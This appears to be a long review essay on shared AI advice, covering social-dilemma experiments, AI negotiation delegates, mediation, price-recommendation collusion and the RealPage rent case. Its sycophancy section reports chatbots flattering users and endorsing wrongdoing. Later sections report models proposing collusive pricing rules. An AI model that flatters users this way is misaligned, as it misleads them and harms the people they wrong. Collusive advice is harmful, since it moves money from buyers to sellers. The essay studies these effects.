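People who design advice also seem to underestimate this problem. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked participants to write recommendation rules for pairs of robots that obeyed only when it was in their own interest. Participants earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, 79% found the best rule within five attempts. In the prisoner's dilemma only 37% did, although the best rule was to recommend defection every time. Many of the others kept recommending mutual cooperation, which the robots would never follow.

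### When only some players have AI help

Aharon and colleagues gave both players the same chatbot, whereas Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, gave a chatbot to only one player in each pair and told both players about it. The chatbot ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and had no instruction to favour either choice. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 points and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got nothing.

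Twenty-eight percent of the players with AI help cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role when neither side had a chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant. In the pairs without a chatbot, the two roles were identical, yet 48% cooperated in one and 36% in the other, so a 12-point gap can arise by chance. The unassisted partners of AI users cooperated 34% of the time, almost the same as the 36% in their role when neither side had a chatbot. They saw AI users as more competitive, but this didn't noticeably change how they played.

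In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) did find an effect on people without AI. Participants played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. A token was worth 1 coin to its owner if kept and 0.4 coins to every group member if contributed. The players in the main comparison were all barred from using AI. Those who knew that the ban covered everyone contributed 9.53 tokens on average, and those who knew that some others might use AI contributed 7.39.

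That is a fall of 22%, caused only by the possibility that someone else was getting advice. The evidence is not strong (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test with about 80 people per group). The result also complicates the expectations explanation, because people's forecasts of what others would contribute barely changed, from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens. Their estimates of what others would consider an appropriate contribution fell much more, from 8.64 to 6.61. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. At least 73% of people in each group were still conditional cooperators, but they matched increases in others' contributions less closely when AI might be involved.

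An adviser that serves only some players can therefore reduce cooperation among people it doesn't advise. Shaki and colleagues' model does not have this effect because every player in it has a provider.

### What models advise by default

Companies don't normally instruct their chatbots to promote cooperation or defection in a dilemma, so the default advice matters. Atella-Suri and Kube posed as participants and asked two models for advice on the public goods game, in 100 separate conversations with each model. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 conversations. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

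If their conversations are independent, two people who both use Gemini would get opposite advice about 46% of the time, with one told to give everything and the other to give nothing. In a group of four Gemini users, all four would get the same one of these recommendations only about 12% of the time. If all four used ChatGPT instead, they would all be told to free-ride about 81% of the time.

ChatGPT also advised low effort when cooperation was in everyone's interest. In a second game, each player chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project whose return depended on the lowest contribution. Each player got 32 coins if everyone put in 20 hours and 20 coins if everyone put in none. If the others worked all 20 hours, a player privately advised to do the same would gain nothing by working less. Yet ChatGPT recommended zero hours in 81 of 100 conversations, while Gemini recommended 20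 in 95. Which chatbot these players used could matter more than whether they all used the same one.

Recent models behave similarly when they play for themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a one-off prisoner's dilemma when they had no information about how similar they were to the other player. GPT-4o, the model in Aharon and colleagues' experiment, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Six of the other eight switched to full cooperation at some point between 60% and 80% reported similarity, but GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Telling a chatbot that the other party uses the same model might therefore change its advice, depending on the model, but advising a person is a different task from playing a game.

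Models also differ in how they judge people who cooperate or refuse to. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, collected such judgements from 21 models, then simulated populations that adopted them. The judgements differed enough between models to change how common cooperation became.

A model's answer to a direct question may be a poor guide to what it advises in conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the charity all £97 in 20 out of 20 attempts. In live chats with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did. In 87% of conversations, it affirmed what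 the person was already inclined to do. Atella-Suri and Kube's simulated requests could mislead in the same way, since a real user who leans towards contributing might get a more generous recommendation.

The advice didn't significantly change what people gave, either. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A donor doesn't have to guess what another player will do, so advice can't work through expectations as it can in the dilemma. That could explain why the result differs from Aharon and colleagues', but Maier and colleagues also gave their chatbot no side to promote, which could explain it just as well. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), by contrast, players contributed more to public goods after human advice than after AI advice, and they were willing to pay more for the human advice.

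## Negotiations in which every party has AI help

In the dilemma and the public goods game, following the advice that is best for the group means each player gives something up. Negotiations can be easier because both sides can gain from a deal, either can refuse a bad one, and much of the difficulty is finding out what the other side wants. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations in which everyone could get help from the same AI model.

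### Trading chips

The 243 participants played online in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but the players had different values for red, blue and purple chips, and each knew only her own. The game had nine turns. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. A player's surplus was the rise in the total value of her chips, and the experimenters paid each player her average surplus over three games as a bonus.

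Suppose Anna values red chips at 70 cents and purple ones at 30, while Ben values red at 40 cents and purple at 60. If Ben gives Anna 4 red chips for 4 purple ones, she gains $1.60 and he gains 80 cents. Doubling the trade doubles both gains, so they both want large trades. But they disagree about the terms, because if Anna gave only 3 purple chips for the same 4 red ones, her gain would rise to $1.90 and his would fall to 20 cents.

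This game differs from a prisoner's dilemma because Ben can decline any offer that would leave him worse off, so Anna can't exploit him the way a defector exploits a cooperator. The game is also too complex for players to work out in advance a strategy that is best whatever the others do. An adviser can therefore suggest a larger trade that may benefit Anna, without having to talk her out of a sure gain. The third player could still lose out, because each trade between Anna and Ben changes which chips are left for her to bargain for.

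Zhu and colleagues scored each group by dividing its total surplus by the largest surplus possible given its members' values. The 72 groups without AI, taken from an earlier experiment with the same game (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2025), averaged 0.537. Groups made up entirely of AI agents averaged 0.595 in simulations.

Each group in the new experiment played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

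All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same strategic instructions. Each was given only its own client's values and the public record of play, and was told to maximize that client's surplus. The players therefore shared a model, but it was not instructed to pursue their joint welfare. The Delegate also could not make cooperation stable the way a mediator can, because its moves did not depend on who else had delegated.

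### What the help was worth

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals made with AI help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group score from 0.537 | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Standard error of the change | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| p-value corrected for three tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

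The remaining 21% of players would rather have had no AI. The Advisor was the most popular option, but only the Delegate seems to have helped the groups, raising their surplus by about 16%. Zhu and colleagues call this increase significant in their abstract, but it is no longer significant once they correct for having tested three kinds of help. They also compared each kind with the earlier groups instead of with the other kinds. Comparing the kinds with each other would be more reliable, because the same people played with all three.

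The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Groups with the Delegate scored about 0.62, although people still made half the proposals. If the gain came only from the model's better offers, these groups should have scored between the 0.537 of human groups and the 0.595 of all-AI groups. The excess over 0.595 is well within the margin of error, but it suggests that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

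Access to the Delegate raised individual players' surplus by 0.028 from a baseline of 0.179 (p = 0.067, or 0.20 after correction). About 65% of players used it for at least one proposal. Zhu and colleagues divide 0.028 by that share to get a tentative estimate of 0.043 for the gain from delegating. They acknowledge that this estimate is too high if the delegators' trading partners also gained, because it credits the whole gain to the delegators.

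The researchers do think the partners gained. Players who had access to the Delegate but never used it for a proposal averaged 0.218, which is 21.6% more than the baseline and slightly more than the 0.201 averaged by players who used it. There is no sign in these figures that the Delegate took advantage of people who negotiated for themselves, which is a common worry about AI negotiators.

But the evidence that the Delegate caused the 21.6% gain is weak. The p-value is 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after. These players chose to do without help, and Zhu and colleagues warn that they may simply have been better traders. They also point out that players who declined the Advisor scored slightly below the baseline, even though their opponents were making AI-assisted trades of similar number and quality. Players did not gain measurably more when their opponents used AI for more of their proposals.

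If the gain is real, it creates a mild free-rider problem, since a player might do best by not delegating while the other two do. The gain might also depend on players not knowing about the AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that players who knew might have bargained more defensively, and Atella-Suri and Kube's participants contributed less to a public good when they thought others might be using AI.

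### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call the "human filter". The same model provided all three kinds of help, but the Advisor's and Coach's suggestions could affect the negotiation only if a person acted on them.

People often did without the AI's advice, especially when responding to offers, where they used it only about a quarter of the time. When players asked the Advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29% of the time. About half of these changes made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. On average, they reduced it by 0.58 chips. The Coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed their proposal after getting its comments, and when deciding whether to accept an offer, they stuck with their first decision 96% of the time.

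The earlier experiment found that people on their own tend to propose cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip, partly because these seem fair. The model had instructions to avoid very cautious trades, since each player could make only three proposals. AI-assisted proposals averaged 12 to 13 chips, compared with about 10 for unassisted ones. One player who preferred the Advisor liked that they "still have full control", and another who wanted no AI wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". Anna disobeyed in the dilemma because she could see a sure profit in it, but that wasn't why these players disobeyed.

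The filter clearly existed, but it doesn't explain the Delegate's advantage very well. Zhu and colleagues' data on accepted trades show why:

| Who proposed the trade | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Player with AI help, or the Delegate | 158 trades, $3.20 each | 160 trades, $3.29 each |
| Player without AI help | 157 trades, $2.68 each | 186 trades, $3.11 each |

The dollar figures are the average joint surplus of the two traders. AI-assisted trades (top row) were almost as numerous and as profitable with the Advisor as with the Delegate, which suggests that people were not spoiling the Advisor's proposals. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra surplus in Delegate games came from trades that people proposed on their own.

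Zhu and colleagues believe that the Delegate's bolder offers improved the whole market, including the trades people proposed themselves. That is possible, but it's hard to see why equally good trades in the Advisor games had no similar effect. Time pressure may be part of the reason. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left users of the Advisor and the Coach less time to think.

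The Advisor may also have made people too choosy. Those who used it accepted 40% of offers, while those who didn't accepted 50%. Turning down a small gain can make sense for a player who expects a better offer later, but advice meant to serve only that player need not account for the proposer's loss. If all three players become choosier, they may all end up with less.

Overriding the advice may also have benefits that the experiment could not measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, even-handed offers build trust between people who will deal with each other again, but the players in the experiment were anonymous strangers who played nine turns, so they had little reason to care about trust. Outsiders may also benefit, as customers would if rival sellers rejected advice to raise their prices.

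### Advice based on one side's account

Even the all-AI groups missed about 40% of the possible surplus. Each agent had to guess how much the other players valued their chips, whereas Zhu and colleagues calculated the maximum surplus as if everyone's values were public. Some of that maximum may be unattainable in nine trades, but an adviser that knew all three players' values could probably do much better than three assistants that each knew only one player's.

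A chatbot that hears only one side of a personal dispute often fills in the rest in the user's favour. Cheng and colleagues measured the consequences in three experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. In one, people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. In the other two, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from Reddit. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Half the participants read a reply that approved of what they had done, and half read one that criticised it.

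Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on willingness to repair | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | −1.34 points (28% lower) | −1.65 to −1.03 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated author | 801 | −1.04 points (21% lower) | −1.36 to −0.71 |
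| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | −0.49 points (10% lower) | −0.75 to −0.22 |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. But it also appeared in participants' letters to the other person, where 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from a person instead of an AI measurably changed participants' willingness to repair the conflict. They trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected them just as much. They also rated flattering replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to return to whoever had written them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval therefore has a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

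The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". In an earlier test of eight models, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the models accepted the user's framing of a personal problem in 90% of their replies, while people giving advice did so in 60%.

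Asking the chatbot again is unlikely to change whether it clears both parties. Klem and Peters put both sides of a conflict to each consumer chatbot three times, and in 91% of cases this outcome was the same all three times.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with critical ones, so their results don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no adviser. They didn't use a neutral reply as a baseline, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also didn't test a chatbot that had heard from both parties.

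### A number that neither side could see

*AI Mediation*, published by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes a dispute in which ChatGPT advised a mediator who had heard both sides. The mediator, Myer Sankary, was handling a claim over the wrongful termination of a lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 from the lease's guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000.

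Sankary thought ChatGPT's number was more than the tenant's side would pay. He kept it to himself and asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept it unseen if further talks failed. Both sides said yes and went back to negotiating. The tenant's side eventually offered $270,000, and the landlord accepted. Both sides learned ChatGPT's number only after signing, and they remained satisfied with the deal.

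The arrangement resembles the devices in Forges and Ray's review that players commit to before seeing the recommendations. If Sankary had just announced $275,000, the tenant's side could have refused it, as he expected. While the number was hidden, each side could hope for a favourable one but risked a bad one. Neither side could change the number by taking a more extreme position, because ChatGPT had produced it before they agreed to be bound by it.

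This changed what each side faced if the talks failed. If both thought the hidden number was equally likely to be anywhere between $120,000 and $550,000, they would expect $335,000 on average. If they also disliked risk, both would prefer a certain deal near that figure. The actual settlement was $65,000 lower, perhaps because the parties expected a lower number or the tenant's side bargained harder.

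The Program on Negotiation's explanation is instead that the parties were sceptical of AI and didn't want to leave the decision to it. If so, ChatGPT helped because they distrusted it. A sealed figure from a retired judge might have worked just as well, or less well if the parties had been happy to wait for it.

One case can show that lawyers and their clients will sometimes agree to a procedure like this, and that a settlement can follow. But the procedure may not have caused the settlement, since these parties might have settled without it. The case is also weak evidence of how often the method works, because mediators have more reason to publicise a success than a failure. This account is second-hand, from an article on the website Mediate.

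The two figures are strikingly close, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT's number was fair or that it influenced the parties, who hadn't seen it. Sankary had seen it and could have steered them towards it without meaning to, or the model and the lawyers may have weighed the same facts similarly. *AI can now resolve commercial disputes* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025) describes giving a language model the documents from twelve past disputes. The model wasn't shown the settlements, but in every case it proposed a figure within 10% of the actual amount. This suggests that a model can sometimes predict where two sides will settle, though the evidence is weaker because the writer had first refined the prompts and doesn't report testing them on a fresh set of cases. Such predictions would be useful to a mediator even if the parties never followed the model's advice.

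Parties may misreport their preferences even to an adviser they share. Suppose the adviser tries to divide the gains from Anna and Ben's chip trade equally, and Ben says that purple chips are worth 45 cents each to him when they are worth 60. In the swap of 4 red chips for 4 purple ones, the adviser would calculate his gain as 20 cents instead of 80 and advise Anna to offer him more. A landlord who demands $550,000 may be misreporting in the same way.

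## Price recommendations to rival sellers in the laboratory

Anna and Ben can both gain from trading chips without making anyone outside the game worse off, whereas rival sellers who cooperate gain at their customers' expense. Economists have tested whether advice can get such sellers to cooperate. In several experiments, advice meant to keep prices high left prices unchanged or even lowered them.

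In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) put 162 people into markets of three sellers with identical products and no costs. In each round, the sellers simultaneously chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. Thirty simulated buyers then each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, or were split equally among the sellers tied for the lowest price.

If all three sellers charge 10, each earns 100. A seller who cuts her price to 9 while the others stay at 10 gets all 30 buyers and earns 270, and the others earn nothing. If the only possible prices were 10 and 9, each seller would earn more by charging 9 whatever the others chose, but all three would then earn 90 instead of 100. This is a dilemma game, and the same reasoning applies to 9 and 8 and each lower pair of prices, down to 2 and 1. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, everyone charges 1 and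 earns 10.

The buyers pay 300 in total when the price is 10 and 30 when it is 1. They buy the same amount in both cases, so cooperation between the sellers is collusion that creates no value and only moves 270 from the buyers to the sellers.

### How long a punishment has to last

The sellers in a market met repeatedly, with a 95% chance of another round after each one. A seller who cares about her expected earnings should therefore value a point in the next round at 0.95 of a point now. This number is her discount factor, $\delta$.

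In a trigger strategy, a seller charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges a low price for a fixed number of rounds or, in the harshest version, forever. Three sellers could do this without an adviser, but a recommendation can settle the high price, the punishment and when the punishment ends, which they would otherwise have to coordinate without talking.

Hunold and Werner gave every seller in a market the same non-binding recommendation in each round. The participants knew that the others had received it too, and that the algorithm was designed to maximise the sellers' total profit over the whole game. They didn't know its rule but could learn it from experience. Unlike in Chicken, the advice does not have to be secret, because repeated play can make it worthwhile to charge 10 even when everyone knows what the others were advised.

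The first of their two algorithms, RecTheory, works as follows:

1. In the first round, it recommends 10.
2. As long as all three sellers charge 10, it keeps recommending 10.
3. If any seller charges something else, it recommends 1 to everyone for the next three rounds, whatever they charge in those rounds.
4. It then returns to recommending 10.

The second, RecSoft, punishes more gently:

1. In the first round, it recommends 10.
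2. If the sellers' prices differed in the previous round, it recommends the lowest of them.
3. If all three charged the same price, whatever it was, it recommends 10.

To see why RecTheory needs three rounds of punishment, suppose the other two sellers always follow its advice. After the punishment ends, a seller who undercut once is in the same position as one who always obeyed, so only the rounds up to then matter. Undercutting at 9 earns 270 once and 10 in each punishment round. With future rounds discounted, the totals are:

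| Punishment rounds | Obey throughout | Undercut once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 280 |
| 2 | 285 | 289 |
| 3 | 371 | 297 |

Two rounds are just too few. In general, a punishment of $T$ rounds deters undercutting if

$$\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T \;\ge\; \frac{270-100}{100-10} \approx 1.89.$$

The left side is 1.85 for two rounds and 2.71 for three. Sellers also have a reason to carry out the punishment, because a seller who charges more than 1 while the others charge 1 sells nothing. RecTheory's advice therefore satisfies obedience in every round, as long as each seller expects the others to obey.

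RecSoft's advice does not deter undercutting, as Hunold and Werner prove in the online appendix. If a seller undercuts at 9, the algorithm recommends 9 in the next round, everyone earns 90, and the recommendation returns to 10. The undercutter gets $270 + 0.95 \times 90 = 355.5$ over the two rounds, compared with 195 for obeying. Hunold and Werner tested RecSoft anyway because people in earlier experiments rarely punished as harshly as the theory recommends, so gentler advice might have been easier to follow.

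### What the sellers did with the advice

The recommendations seemed to influence prices. For each extra point in the recommended price, sellers charged 0.57 points more under RecTheory and 0.22 more under RecSoft. These estimates probably overstate the influence of the advice, because the algorithms respond to the previous round's prices, which also affect what sellers do next. The estimate for both algorithms together fell from 0.38 to 0.20 once Hunold and Werner accounted for each seller's own recent prices. On average, sellers charged 3.55 points less than the algorithms recommended when the recommendation was 10, and 1.77 points more when it was lower.

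Each condition had six groups of nine people, who played three games against different members of their own group. The table gives the average market price, meaning the lowest of the three sellers' prices, in different groups:

| | Lowest group | Median | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| RecTheory | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| RecSoft | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

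RecSoft lowered the average price by about 1.5 points, which saved the buyers around 46 points a round. RecTheory had no clear effect on the average price. The estimate was a rise of 0.44 points with a standard error of 0.90, so a rise of two points would also fit the data. RecTheory clearly made the groups differ more from one another, with some colluding more than any group without advice and others competing harder. This difference in spread is statistically significant, though it rests on six groups per condition.

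In 86% of the markets with advice, at least one seller departed from the recommended price of 10 in the first round. Under RecTheory, three rounds of low recommendations followed, and then the recommendation returned to 10. In the more collusive groups, most sellers had learned not to undercut, and prices stayed high. In the others, someone undercut again, and prices remained low for the rest of the experiment.

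Under RecSoft, the first price cut usually led to further cuts. The recommendation in the second round averaged 5.33, and a seller who expected her rivals to charge 5 could take the whole market by charging 4. The algorithm then recommended 4, which gave sellers a reason to charge 3. In the first game, the recommendation took an average of 5.4 rounds to return to 10, longer than the punishment under RecTheory, which was supposed to be harsher. By then, many markets had reached a price of 1. The algorithm recommended 10 because all three sellers were charging the same price, but they kept charging 1.

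Hunold and Werner also asked participants how willing they were to punish unfair behaviour even if doing so left them worse off. In markets where this willingness was low, both algorithms lowered prices. A possible reason is that these sellers would have ignored a small price cut, but the algorithm recommended that everyone punish it, and prices never recovered. Where willingness was high, the algorithms appeared to raise prices, but the effect was not statistically significant. This explanation is tentative, since participants answered the question after playing, and Hunold and Werner also tested five other traits.

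A provider may want collusive advice to work because many online platforms take a percentage of each sale, so higher prices bring them more revenue. A platform could raise its percentage instead, but Hunold and Werner show that this is a poor substitute. A higher percentage raises prices only by raising the sellers' effective costs, which cuts their profits and may drive them away, whereas collusive advice raises both prices and the sellers' joint profits.

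### Delegating prices or overriding advice

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let sellers choose whether to use a collusive algorithm. The 300 participants played five games in markets with two sellers and 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120, but a seller who undercut the other by charging 3 earned 180. A third of the participants had no algorithm, a third could delegate their prices to one for a whole game, and a third could adopt it as an adviser and override it in any round.

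The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations against other algorithms. It charges 4 in the first round and after any round in which both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1. After any other outcome, it charges 1. A single round of punishment is enough because undercutting one rival is less tempting than undercutting two. Over two rounds, cooperating with the algorithm earns $120 + 0.95 \times 120 = 234$, and undercutting it once earns $180 + 0.95 \times 30 = 208.5$.

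Average market prices nevertheless ended up lower with the algorithm than without it:

| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Could delegate | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Could take advice and override it | 2.09 | 2.22 |

This is partly because sellers without the algorithm learned to collude by themselves, which is easier for two sellers than for three. But the algorithm also caused problems.

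When both sellers delegated, the price was always 4. After the first game, both delegated in only about a quarter of the markets, and just one did in about half. The other seller could work out from the early prices that she was facing the algorithm. In 44 of the 127 markets with one delegator, she then repeatedly exploited it. She charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, charged 1 during the punishment that followed so that the algorithm would return to 4, and then undercut it again.

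This cycle earns the undercutter an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 she would get by cooperating, and leaves the seller who delegated with only 15. Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen figures on its past performance, so Normann and colleagues think the undercutters wanted to beat the other seller, even if they earned less themselves. Delegating was still more profitable on average, whatever the other seller did. But a seller who had just lost badly to an undercutter had little reason to believe that, and fewer people delegated in later games.

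A mediator of the kind Monderer and Tennenholtz describe would have protected its clients better, because it would have charged a low price whenever only one seller had delegated. Normann and colleagues' algorithm ignored who had delegated. It started at a price of 4 against every opponent and returned to that price after each punishment.

People were more willing to adopt the algorithm when they could override it (82% on average, compared with 53% for delegation). Both sellers adopted it in most of these markets, but they often departed from its advice. When it recommended 4, some charged less. When it recommended 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time. A seller who did this may have been trying to restore the high price, but unless her rival did the same, she prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm ended it once both of them charged 1. One punishment lasted 21 rounds.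 RecTheory avoids this problem by ending its punishments after three rounds, whatever the sellers charge.

The results differ when experimenters decide who uses an algorithm. Werner (2025) studied self-learning algorithms that set prices themselves, and found that prices in two-seller markets tended to rise with the number of algorithms. In three-seller markets, algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. So the algorithms could collude, but Normann and colleagues' participants often declined to use theirs or overrode it.

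### Shared and individual recommendations

Giving every seller the same price recommendation may be a mistake if the aim is to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) compared shared recommendations with individual ones. In the first experiment, 107 people set prices from 10 to 100 for ten rounds, in groups of three that changed every round. The seller with the lowest price earned that price, and the others earned nothing. The recommendations varied randomly around 55.

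Sellers with individual recommendations set starting prices about 7 points higher than sellers without advice, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.096 in a two-sided test). Sellers with a shared recommendation started no higher. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that a seller with a shared recommendation knows exactly which price to undercut, whereas a seller with an individual one has to guess. Private advice worked in Chicken for a similar reason. But in this experiment each seller still gained by undercutting, and prices fell over the ten rounds with both kinds of advice.

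The advice had a more lasting effect in their second experiment. The 129 participants acted as sellers in fixed groups of three. Each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. In equilibrium each seller produces 24.75 units, but all three would earn more by producing 16.5 each. The collusive algorithm calculated a seller's best reply to her rivals' previous output and recommended producing 8.25 units less, the difference between 24.75 and 16.5. Sellers who received this advice individually produced less than the equilibrium amount and earned more. Rebholz and colleagues did not test a shared version of the advice.

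The algorithm could not have kept the sellers in a group at 16.5 units each. If everyone produced that amount, each seller's best reply would be to produce 33, and the algorithm would recommend 24.75. The algorithm still reduced output, although Forges and Ray report a proof that non-binding advice cannot do so in a one-off game of this kind. But these sellers met repeatedly, and some may simply have trusted the advice.

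### Software that steers sellers towards the same rule

Shared guidance raised prices much more in an experiment where sellers chose pricing rules instead of prices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had 483 pairs of people use a dashboard modelled on commercial pricing software. Each seller chose a starting price from 2 to 10, a rule for what to charge after winning a sale and another for what to charge after losing one. The two sellers then competed under these rules for one sale in each of 50 periods. They played five games and could change their rules only between games.

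Both sellers in a pair saw the same version of the dashboard, as they might if they used the same provider. There were six versions:

| Version of the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Plain | 3.43 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, and a chatbot that reinforced it | 4.15 |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning, and one button for a cooperative rule | 5.28 |

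The button in the last version selected "tit-for-tat", a rule that matches the rival's price, with a starting price of 10. The dashboard displayed an explanation that both sellers could earn more if both used it. Two sellers using this rule share the sales at 10 and average 5 each per period. A seller who started at 9 instead would earn 9 for a period or two, until her rival matched her, and then average 4.5 for the rest of the game, so she would earn less over 50 periods. Only 40% of the rules in this condition were of the tit-for-tat type, yet the average price was more than 50% higher than with the plain dashboard.

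This advice may have succeeded, where Normann and colleagues' algorithm failed, because both sellers had to commit to a rule. Neither could accept a recommendation and then undercut it mid-game, and punishment was automatic. But the experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Part of the rise remained when only one seller had seen the button. Hillenbrand and colleagues used the rules people had written for the first game to simulate matches between sellers who had seen the button and sellers with the plain dashboard. The average price was 0.63 higher than when both had the plain dashboard. A provider could therefore raise prices somewhat even if it advised only one of the sellers in a market.

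The neutral chatbot's failure to raise prices is weak evidence about current AI advisers because the chatbot ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models write the rules themselves, Llama's rules led to lower prices than people reached with the plain dashboard. Newer models with their reasoning mode switched on mostly chose tit-for-tat rules with high starting prices, and one of them, GLM-5, reached higher prices than people did with any version. The models' only instruction was to maximise their own profit, so a seller who asked one of them for a good pricing rule might get a collusive one that nobody intended.

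Sellers in all these experiments knew how their market worked, so they could learn nothing about demand from the advice. Hunold and Werner chose this design to isolate the effect of coordination, and they suspect that advice would lead to more collusion if sellers had other reasons to follow it. A landlord who is unsure what tenants will pay has such a reason, because the recommended rent may be the best estimate available.

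## Rent-setting software used by competing landlords

Competing landlords in the US often buy rent recommendations from the same Texas software company, RealPage. Since 2022, renters, states and the US Justice Department have accused RealPage of helping these landlords raise rents together.

### From private records to a recommended rent

Property managers use software to collect rent, manage leases and log repairs, and in the early 2000s some makers of this software began recommending rents as well. RealPage sold a product called YieldStar. In 2017 it bought its main rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), but kept it separate from YieldStar, and in 2020 it began selling a newer product, AI Revenue Management. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that these products covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023, which was a tenth of American rentals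 but over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 units.

A pricing-software vendor can have a large market share in a city where every landlord is small. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, this index is below 80 for apartment building ownership in each of the ten cities they examined most closely. For pricing software in Seattle, it is close to 3,000, above the 1,800 threshold at which the Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated.

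The software starts with each landlord's own records, such as signed rents, discounts, vacancies, lease end dates and inquiries from prospective tenants. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describes three models in AI Revenue Management. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. According to RealPage, the software also pools rent data from many properties to estimate how much demand falls when the rent rises. It then recommends a rent and shows the manager two buttons, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates".

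Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the software's recommendations. Sellers in the pricing experiments, who had nothing to learn about demand from the advice, were much less likely to follow it.

How much tenants pay depends partly on how the software counts people who move. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it raises its rent by 1%. Some of those tenants move to another building that uses the same software. That is a loss for the landlord but not for the vendor's clients as a group, so a vendor that wants the highest total profit for its clients would recommend a higher rent than the landlord would choose alone. RealPage has not published enough about its calculations to show whether its software counts these moves as losses.

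### What renters and the Justice Department alleged

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters filed a series of lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The renters alleged a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier (the hub) instead of talking to each other. One complaint accused RealPage of facilitating an agreement among landlords "not to compete on price".

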